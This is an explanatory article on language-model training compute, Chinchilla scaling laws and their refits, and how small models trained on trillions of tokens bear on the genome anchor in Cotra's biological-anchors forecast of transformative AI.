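# Small language models trained on trillions of tokens, and what they do to compute estimates based on the human genome

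## Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a computer program that estimates the probability of each possible next token, a short piece of text, given the text so far. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The quality of the predictions depends mostly on the size of the model, the amount of text it was trained on, and the amount of arithmetic used in training. Developers now train models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 10 to 36 trillion tokens. That is up to thousands of times more text than the usual rule for minimizing training compute recommends.

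Some of these models have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a well-known forecast of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra (2020) considered the possibility that transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI able to transform the world economy, might need only about that many parameters. Cotra then used that number to estimate how much computation the training would take. The small models can be used to check parts of this estimate.

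### The basic quantities

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, the type of program that underlies all current language models. The network turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. The parameters start with random values, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a computer runs the model on real text a great many times, each time comparing its predictions with what actually came next and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved them.

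The pieces of text are called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one splits into several. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens for training, or about 0.7 words per token. The usual rule of thumb for English is 0.75 words per token, so a trillion tokens is around 750 billion words. A person reading four words a second without a break would need almost 6,000 years to read that many.

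Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a one in twenty chance. No model can reach a loss of zero, because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next.

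A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. This total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

### Why training costs six FLOP per parameter per token

Kaplan and colleagues explain that a model uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition when it processes a token. This forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

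Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters. It starts from the error in the prediction and goes back through the layers one at a time. At each layer it has to find out two things: how the loss would change if each of the layer's parameters changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed. The second result is necessary because those inputs came out of the layer before, which needs its own corrections. Each of the two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass costs about 4 FLOP per parameter. Together the two passes come to 6:

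training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers often write this as C ≈ 6ND, with N for the number of parameters and D (for data) for the number of tokens.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 2 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the forward passes and twice that for the backward passes, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in about 33 hours. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or almost four years on the same machine.

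The formula is an approximation that leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the passages that the model handles at once. In a model whose layers pass along 2,048 numbers per token, it would add only about 4 percent to the forward pass with the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used, but about 17 percent with passages of 4,096 tokens and more than 100 percent with passages of 32,768. Kaplan and colleagues also left out of N the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which can be a substantial share of all parameters in very small models. Neither omission matters much when comparing training runs that differ in compute by a factor of a thousand.

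### Compute-optimal training, overtraining and overfitting

Since the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can trade one for the other. The 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the example could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, one with half a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, or one with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. These splits result in different losses, and the split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

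The rule of thumb puts it at about 20 tokens per parameter. It goes back to Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase size and text in equal proportion. Their own demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which is exactly 20 to 1. (It also gives a check on the formula. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, very close to the budget of 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues had set out to match.)

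"Tokens per parameter" is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has 20,000 tokens per parameter, which is 1,000 times the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. People quote both the ratio and the multiple, so it is worth checking which one they mean.

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. The developer could have reached a lower loss for the same compute by training a larger model on less text, but a larger model is often not an option. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, the programmer Giles Thomas gives the example of a model for mobile phones, whose memory limits the number of parameters. A developer in that position can still improve the model by training it on more text.

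Overfitting is different, and almost always bad. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to other text. Its loss on text kept out of training rises while its loss on the training text keeps falling. The usual cause is too little text, repeated too often. When Kaplan and colleagues cut their training text to about 20 million tokens, so that the model went through all of it every 40 updates, overfitting set in very early. A model that sees its training text only once has little opportunity to overfit. Hoffmann and colleagues never ran out of new text, so they could use the loss during training as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.

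A small experiment that Thomas ran in July 2026 shows the difference between overtraining and overfitting. A model in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had reached a loss of 3.419 on held-out text after training on 3.2 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for its size. Thomas then trained the same kind of model on 6.4 billion tokens, which lowered the loss to 3.325. Training on the original 3.2 billion tokens twice gave almost the same loss, 3.326. Both new models were overtrained by a factor of two, but neither was overfitted. The models did overfit later, when Thomas briefly trained them further on a small set of instructions and answers. The held-out loss began to rise on the fourth or fifth pass through that set.

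The experiment also suggests caution in using loss to judge models, because a model that better predicts a certain kind of text does not necessarily do better at other tasks. Thomas had hoped that the extra text would make the models better at following instructions, but their scores on that test barely moved, from 17.5 to between 18 and 19. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model scored 25.7, even though its loss on the held-out text was worse than that of any of the three. These scores come from tiny models and a single homemade test, so they are limited evidence about other models and tests.

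### What the biological anchors report set out to do

Cotra wrote the 2020 report, a draft for comment, while an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The organization wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for transformative AI within ten to twenty years, because the answer would affect how it spent its money. Transformative AI here means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Filan (2021) that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Earlier forecasters, such as Ray Kurzweil, had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this left out training. Someone who owns a computer that could run the brain's "program" still has to find the program, and finding it by training takes far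 more computation than running it once. Cotra therefore set out to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer might be able to afford that much.

Cotra could not answer the first question directly, so she set up six hypotheses based on biology, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarizes. One equates the training compute with all the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, and another with all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Three more assume a neural network with about the computing power of a brain, and differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The sixth, the genome anchor, combines the computing power of a brain with a parameter count taken from the genome. Cotra gave it a weight of 10 percent. The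 combined forecast had its midpoint at around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that date as no longer plausible, but still ranks the report as the landmark forecast of its time.

### One size, very different amounts of training

The genome anchor estimates training compute from a number of parameters, which works only if a model's size helps predict how much data it needs. In 2020 this was a reasonable assumption. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model eight times larger needed only about five times as much text to avoid overfitting. Their formula for the minimum gives about 18 billion tokens for a model with 750 million parameters. They also found that a larger compute budget was best spent mostly on a larger model, with training stopped well before the model had learned all it could.

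Cotra took a similar view, writing that "model parameters determine how much data the model needs to train on". Holden Karnofsky made the same assumption in his summary for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where the cost of training depends on the size of the model and the type of task. He did not include the amount of data as something a developer might choose separately.

Kaplan and colleagues remarked that researchers already tended to train smaller models for longer than was efficient, because their hardware was limited. Their formula gives only the minimum amount of text a model needs to avoid overfitting, so developers can use more.

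Developers have since trained small models on far more tokens. Training a model with 750 million parameters on the 18 billion tokens given by the 2020 formula would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training it on 18 trillion tokens, which is within the range developers now use for small models, would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The two models would occupy the same disk space, but training the second would require a thousand times as much compute. The parameter count alone does not determine how much compute a model of this size "needs".

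## How the genome anchor gets from 750 megabytes to a training cost

The genome supplies only the parameter count for the genome anchor. To calculate the compute needed for training, Cotra also had to estimate how much experience a model of that size requires and how much computation it performs during that experience. She based these figures on estimates of the brain's computing power, experiments with neural networks, and the length of animal generations.

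### The formula and its inputs

Cotra used the same formula for the genome anchor and for the three anchors that assume an ordinary neural network:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the amount of computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in one second, or about three or four words of text. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of data, in subjective seconds, that the model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that convert P into a number of data points. Each data point is one effective horizon of experience, which can range from a single word to years of activity.

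F × H is therefore the cost of one data point, and K × P^α is the number of data points. (The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, which triples the cost of ordinary training. A factor of three matters little next to the uncertainty in the inputs.)

| Input | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| P, parameters | 7.5 × 10⁸ | Bytes in the human genome |
| F, FLOP per subjective second | about 10¹⁶ | Computing power of the human brain, times ten |
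| H, effective horizon length | about 5 subjective years | Length of generations over evolutionary history |
| K, constant | about 1,700 | Evidence on how much data neural networks need |
| α, exponent | about 0.8 | The same evidence |

The value of P follows from the structure of DNA. Each position in the genome holds one of four chemical letters. Recording a letter takes two bits, so one byte holds four positions, and the roughly 3 billion positions of the human genome take up 750 megabytes. Cotra thought this figure was much less uncertain than any estimate of the brain's computing power.

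Converting bytes to parameters requires a bigger assumption. Cotra counted one parameter per byte and allowed for an error of about a factor of a thousand in either direction, which gives a range from 750,000 to 750 billion parameters. She noted in a footnote that a more careful version would have to consider how human-designed architectures compare with the genome, and what fraction of the genome is relevant to brain development.

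To set F, Cotra took a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain and multiplied it by ten, because she expected 2020 architectures to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. The anchors for ordinary neural networks use the same F, but in those anchors a larger F means more parameters, which need more data. Multiplying F by ten therefore multiplies the training compute by about a hundred. In the genome anchor the DNA fixes the parameter count, so the same change multiplies the training compute only by ten.

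In the genome anchor, F stays at 10¹⁶ however few parameters the model has, so P affects the compute estimate only through the number of data points. In a typical language model, a smaller P also reduces the compute needed to process each token.

### How much data the formula asks for

An exponent of 0.8 means that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. Cotra based this value largely on the results of Kaplan and colleagues. For a model eight times larger, an exponent of 0.8 gives 5.3 times as much data, close to the factor of five Kaplan and colleagues reported. She treated both α and K as uncertain and gave each a probability distribution.

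The figure of 1,700 for K appears in an example in which Cotra calculates the cost of training a model to pick up new video games. The model has 3 billion parameters, runs on 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has a horizon of one hour, which leads to a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should know that the printed version contains a slip. It raises 10¹¹, the computation figure, to the power of 0.8, but the stated answer is correct only with the 3 billion parameters in its place.)

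For the genome anchor's 750 million parameters, 750 million to the power of 0.8 is about 12.6 million. Multiplying this by 1,700 gives about 21 billion data points, or about 28 per parameter. This total is close to the minimum of 18 billion tokens from Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

Later research suggested a higher exponent. In a comment on a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton pointed out that data now appeared to grow in proportion to parameters, an exponent of 1. If transformative models were 100,000 times larger than current ones, this would imply ten times the training compute that Cotra's exponent did. There are also theoretical reasons to expect proportional growth, such as the bounds from statistical learning theory that *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* mentions.

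The exponent matters much less for the genome anchor. Hilton's factor of ten comes from extrapolating far beyond the models that researchers had tested, and a model with 750 million parameters is not far beyond them. Cotra gave this as one reason why her estimate for the genome anchor was less spread out than those for the much larger networks. Under the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need 15 billion data points instead of 21 billion, which would lower the estimate by about 30 percent.

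### Why each data point lasts for years

The genome anchor looks like a recipe for an ordinary small model, except that each of its 21 billion data points is several years long.

Cotra's argument for such long horizons starts from how a single model could transform the economy. It could take over a wide range of jobs or greatly speed up research on other powerful technologies. Either way, it would have to handle situations its training data did not cover, so she expected it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does.

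The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, is far less efficient than that. It applies the same simple rule for adjusting the parameters to every piece of data, whereas people can reason about what each piece means. Professional players of the video game StarCraft typically train for a few years, but Cotra estimated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained for 400,000 subjective years. OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained for 7,000 subjective years, and the language model GPT-3 had the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, and Cotra doubted that they would soon design by hand a replacement that could learn like a human.

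Researchers might, however, be able to find a model with a better way of learning by using a simple method, such as gradient descent, to search for it. This is called meta-learning. It involves long horizons because finding out which of two slightly different models learns better requires giving both something substantial to learn and waiting for the results. Cotra thought that evolution had done something similar with animals. Natural selection favored those that learned well, and each test lasted about one generation, typically several months or years.

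For the genome anchor, Cotra therefore let H range from about 3 × 10⁷ to 10⁹ subjective seconds, or 1 to 32 years. The distribution is log-uniform, so a horizon between 2 and 4 years is as likely as one between 4 and 8. The median is about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or 5.5 years.

In one form of training that Cotra had in mind, a population of copies of a model would compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. In another, a model would spend a few subjective years proving a theorem or writing a novel before a human judged the result. Training would take far too long unless these models ran much faster than real time, and at that speed humans could take part in only a tiny proportion of it.

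Cotra called the argument from generations a "naive" default and listed several ways around it. For example, human overseers can reward a step that is likely to help later, as parents praise a child for doing homework, and a model may be able to apply what it has learned from short tasks to longer ones. She allowed for these possibilities in her neural network anchors, whose horizons start at one second, but not in the genome anchor, whose horizons start at a year.

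### Multiplying the inputs

With the central values, one data point costs 10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸ = 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is already about 17 times what Cotra estimated for the entire training of AlphaStar, the most expensive training run of 2019. Multiplying by 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points gives

10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸ × 2.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The model would go through almost 120 billion subjective years of experience.

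Cotra's published median for the genome anchor is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, less than a tenth of this product. She doesn't explain the difference where she presents the median. The median comes from a computer model that combines whole probability distributions, which can shift a median, although the shift is small when the distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Her anchor for an ordinary network with short horizons has a similar gap. Its central values are 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 32 seconds. Their product is about 2 × 10³² FLOP, while the published median is 10³¹.

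A factor of ten is well within the uncertainty of this estimate. Cotra's range for the parameter count alone could make the result about 250 times higher or lower, and her range for the horizon adds another factor of almost six in each direction. When she released the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs well.

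Even the lower figure was far from affordable. Cotra used a price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP and considered that optimistic for 2020. At this price, 3 × 10³³ FLOP would have cost 30 quadrillion dollars, more than 300 times what the world economy produces in a year.

### Two readings of the anchor

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, each containing the instructions for growing a large brain, rather than through all possible brains. If AI researchers could search this way, they would have far fewer parameters to find. An ordinary network with the computing power in Cotra's formula would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or 400,000 times as many as the genome has bytes. This is why the published median for an ordinary network with long horizons is 10³⁸ FLOP, more than 30,000 times the genome anchor's.

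Cotra saw two ways to interpret the genome anchor. Taken literally, it predicts that researchers starting in 2020 would be able to design, within about two to five years, an architecture for a transformative model that has only about 750 million parameters but performs as much computation as a brain. The parameters would correspond to the genome, and some fixed procedure would expand them into a much larger computation.

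Under the other reading, researchers would not need a new architecture. They would train an ordinary, very large network, mostly on short tasks such as predicting the next word, and only some of the data points would have to be long. The genome's size helps estimate how many, because it limits how much evolution could have stored about anything, including how to learn and plan over years. Cotra suggested that its small size may hint that there is relatively little to learn at these timescales.

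With her central values, the formula implies that an ordinary network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If 21 billion of them have to be years long, that is about one in 30,000. If all the others last one subjective second, they would take about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in total, while the long ones would take 4 × 10³⁴, or several thousand times as much. The total training compute would therefore be nearly the same as if the model had only 750 million parameters.

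This makes the data reading a low-compute version of a more general view, which is that long tasks will account for most of the compute used in training. Cotra illustrated the general view by supposing that long tasks make up 1 or 10 percent of the data points. If 1 percent of the data points in the example lasted five and a half years, training would take about 10³⁷ FLOP, or 300 times more than with the share that the genome suggests.

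A share of one in 30,000, averaged over all data points, gives an effective horizon of about an hour and a half. This is within the range of 17 minutes to about a week and a half that Cotra assigned to a different anchor, the ordinary network with medium horizons. On the data reading, then, the two anchors describe much the same kind of training.

### Cotra's doubts

Cotra was "quite skeptical" that researchers could quickly design a genome-like architecture. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, and this one would have to perform millions. Such programs are possible in principle. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computation with few learned values, but its engineers had written most of the program themselves. Building an ordinary network requires little knowledge of how the brain works, because the network learns almost everything in training.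 Researchers who want to remove all but a millionth of the parameters have to design in what the removed parameters would have learned.

She also thought that if this were easy, researchers would already have done it for language, games or images. They had an incentive to, since by her formula a model with a million times fewer parameters needs about 60,000 times less data. Since nobody had built such a model, she thought researchers would probably first have to understand how the genome codes for brain development, or invent something equally good without that understanding.

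Today's small language models are not evidence against this objection, because they perform the usual few FLOP per parameter for each token, so their computation per token is small too.

Even with a suitable architecture, someone would still have to find the right values for its 750 million parameters, and Cotra saw very little evidence that gradient descent could do this. When each parameter influences millions of operations, a small change could have complicated effects. Training might take a less direct path to a good solution, need much longer to reach the desired performance, or be unable to use gradients at all. In any of these cases, the data requirement would probably grow faster with the number of parameters than it does for ordinary networks, and the formula's values of K and α would be too low. This seems to be the most serious problem for the literal reading, since the formula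 applies a rule learned from ordinary networks to a very different kind of model.

Cotra found the data reading more convincing but was still somewhat skeptical. She argued that if the genome really set the cost of learning to learn, training a model to pick up a new video game should have been cheap enough for someone to succeed by 2020. She also did not think genome size was clearly a better guide to the share of long data points than the alternatives.

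### The weight of the anchor in the forecast

Because of these doubts, Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 percent, which she based mostly on the data reading. The weight is her probability that the minimum compute needed for a transformative model, using 2020 methods, is close to the anchor's estimate.

She chose the weights partly from the top down. She thought it about 90 percent likely that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and about 80 percent likely that an ordinary network with long horizons, or something requiring less compute, would be. She then divided the 80 percent among the lower-compute anchors according to how plausible she found them, and acknowledged that people with other intuitions might divide it differently.

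| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

(The weights here are those in Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's summary has the short-horizon and long-horizon networks the other way round, at 15 and 20 percent.)

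Cotra also adjusted for what companies had already tried. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10²³ FLOP, could produce a transformative model, someone would probably have trained one by 2020. She therefore ruled out anything below that amount and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions toward the upper end. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability but less than 5 percent of the genome anchor's, because the genome anchor's median was more than a million times higher than the amounts she had marked down.

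## How model size and data trade off for a fixed amount of compute

Cotra took her data requirement largely from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers derive these formulas by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The formulas can also give a rough estimate of how much a small model gains from trillions of extra tokens, and how well a larger model could have done with the same compute.

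### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws. In a power law, every doubling of an input multiplies the result by the same factor. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as the model had plenty of text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending most of a growing compute budget on a larger model. It found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with 1,000 times more compute would therefore train a model about 155 times larger on about 6.5 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit this pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same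 number. Both models had fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, found a problem with the 2020 measurements. A model does best if its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, has come down by the time training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all their models, about 130 billion tokens long, and took the losses for shorter training from partway through these runs. The rate was still too high at that point, so the losses were worse than those of a short run with a schedule matched to its length. This contributed to the 2020 conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

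The 2020 models were also generally smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those that Hoffmann and colleagues trained had more than 500 million. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that later researchers traced part of the disagreement to the 2020 parameter counts, which left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

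### Three ways to find the optimum

In their 2022 experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to estimate, in three ways, the best split of a fixed amount of compute between model size and data.

One method was to train each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time, with the learning rate schedule matched to the length, and then find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute.

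In another method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed the compute first. It set nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, with fewer tokens for the larger models. Plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, because the smallest models couldn't make good use of the text and the largest had seen too little of it. The paper fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the optimal size for that budget.

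Finally, they fitted a single formula to the losses of all the runs.

| Method | Best size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each amount of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| One formula for all losses | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

All three methods indicate that when compute grows tenfold, the number of parameters and the amount of training text should each grow roughly threefold. The first method estimates that the optimal amount of text is 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one with 10 billion parameters.

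Hoffmann and colleagues also tested both rules at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, where the 2020 rule gave a model size of about 4.7 billion parameters and the new one about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. At a much larger scale, Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60 percent.

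### The loss formula

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss of a perfect predictor. A/N^α is the additional loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the additional loss due to limited training. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to real runs.

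The best split follows from a short calculation. Since C = 6ND, making the model 1 percent larger at the same compute means training it on about 1 percent fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the term A/N^α by about α percent of its value, and the missing text raises B/D^β by about β percent of its value. At the optimum the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving gives

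N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the best model size and number of tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If α is larger than β, the number of tokens should grow faster than the number of parameters.

However, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published don't match their other results. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the constants imply an optimum of 40 billion parameters and about 2.4 trillion tokens, or around 60 tokens per parameter. Their other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

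### The 2024 refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. They set aside five runs with very little text for their size, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

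This matches the reconstructed data much better than the published constants. The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best solution because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run.

The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper on recovering data from charts, reports a separate reconstruction of 115 points that gave an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval more than forty times as wide as the original.

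With the refitted constants, the best use of Chinchilla's compute budget is a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind trained. The best ratio changes little with scale, falling from about 23 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP to 16 at 10²⁶. But Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The parameter counts listed in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2 percent from the counts calculated from the models' dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

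### Whether 20 to 1 holds for newer data

These checks all rely on the same training runs from 2022. Developers now filter their text more carefully and include more code and mathematics, which could change the best balance of model size and data.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters seems to depend on the text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models trained on two modern collections of filtered web pages did best with 10 to 12 tokens per parameter at every compute budget tested. This fits an earlier result from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned by Besiroglu and colleagues, that better text lowers the best ratio.

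Code may have the opposite effect. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted constants to 117 training runs, and they imply about 125 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters. But the evidence is mixed, since Hoffmann and colleagues had found that model size and data should grow at nearly equal rates for code too.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models on a mixture of web text, mathematics and code. They concluded that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and that the best ratio rises steadily for larger budgets. Under the 20 to 1 rule, a budget of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP trains a model with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the rule may work best close to the sizes that matter here.

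The optimum can also depend on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, while scores on tests of memorized knowledge kept improving as that ratio fell.

Some of the spread probably comes from the methods. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that fitting parabolas to the valleys gives a biased answer whenever α and β differ, even with perfect data, because the valleys are not parabolas. They reanalyzed the experiments behind Meta's Llama 3 and found that this method put the optimal number of tokens about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did.

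The answers should also differ because the best ratio is sensitive to A and B. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) treats both exponents as fixed at one third and lets only A and B vary with the data and the architecture. The best ratio is then the cube of B/A, so a 26 percent increase in B/A doubles it.

A small error in the ratio wastes little compute. Czech and colleagues estimate that the 60 percent excess in tokens would waste only 6.5 percent of the compute. The small models are also so far from all of these optima that it hardly matters which one is used for comparison. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens has 60,000 tokens per parameter, which is 3,000 times the usual ratio and almost 500 times the high figure for code.

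### Two small models, by the formula

For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the refitted formula gives a size term of 0.427. Adding E gives 2.24, the lowest loss a model of this size could reach with unlimited text. At the compute-optimal 12 billion tokens, the data term is 0.429 and the loss is 2.67. At 36 trillion tokens, the data term falls to 0.023 and the loss to 2.27. This drop in loss means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 7 percent to about 10 percent.

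Half of this improvement is complete by 69 billion tokens, and 90 percent by 2.2 trillion. Doubling the data from 12 to 24 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.096, while doubling it from 18 to 36 trillion lowers it by less than 0.007.

The model that reaches the same final loss with the least training compute must meet the optimum condition above, so the size term makes up 51 percent of its loss above E and the data term makes up 49 percent. That model has 3.5 billion parameters and is trained on 75 billion tokens. The table gives the same calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

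| | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 20 tokens per parameter | 2.67 (12 billion tokens) | 2.16 (160 billion tokens) |
| Loss after long training | 2.27 (36 trillion tokens) | 2.02 (15 trillion tokens) |
| Lowest possible loss at this size | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Compute for the long training | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute-optimal model with the same loss | 3.5 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 34 billion parameters, 645 billion tokens |
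| Compute for that model | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Extra compute for the smaller model | 81 times | 5.5 times |

Training the 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as training the compute-optimal 34-billion-parameter model in the right-hand column, which would reach a loss of 2.02 instead of 2.27. Developers usually train a small model for this long because it costs less to run, so an overtrained model can be the better choice for heavy use, according to *About Delphi*, Marin Community's description of a compute-optimal model.

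### How far to trust the example

Both small models were trained on far more tokens than any run in the 2022 experiments. The longest of those runs used 500 billion tokens, so the formula has to extrapolate by a factor of 72 for one model and 30 for the other. Extrapolation is risky even for ordinary models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method. They then compared the compute needed to reach a given loss, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates from equally good fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

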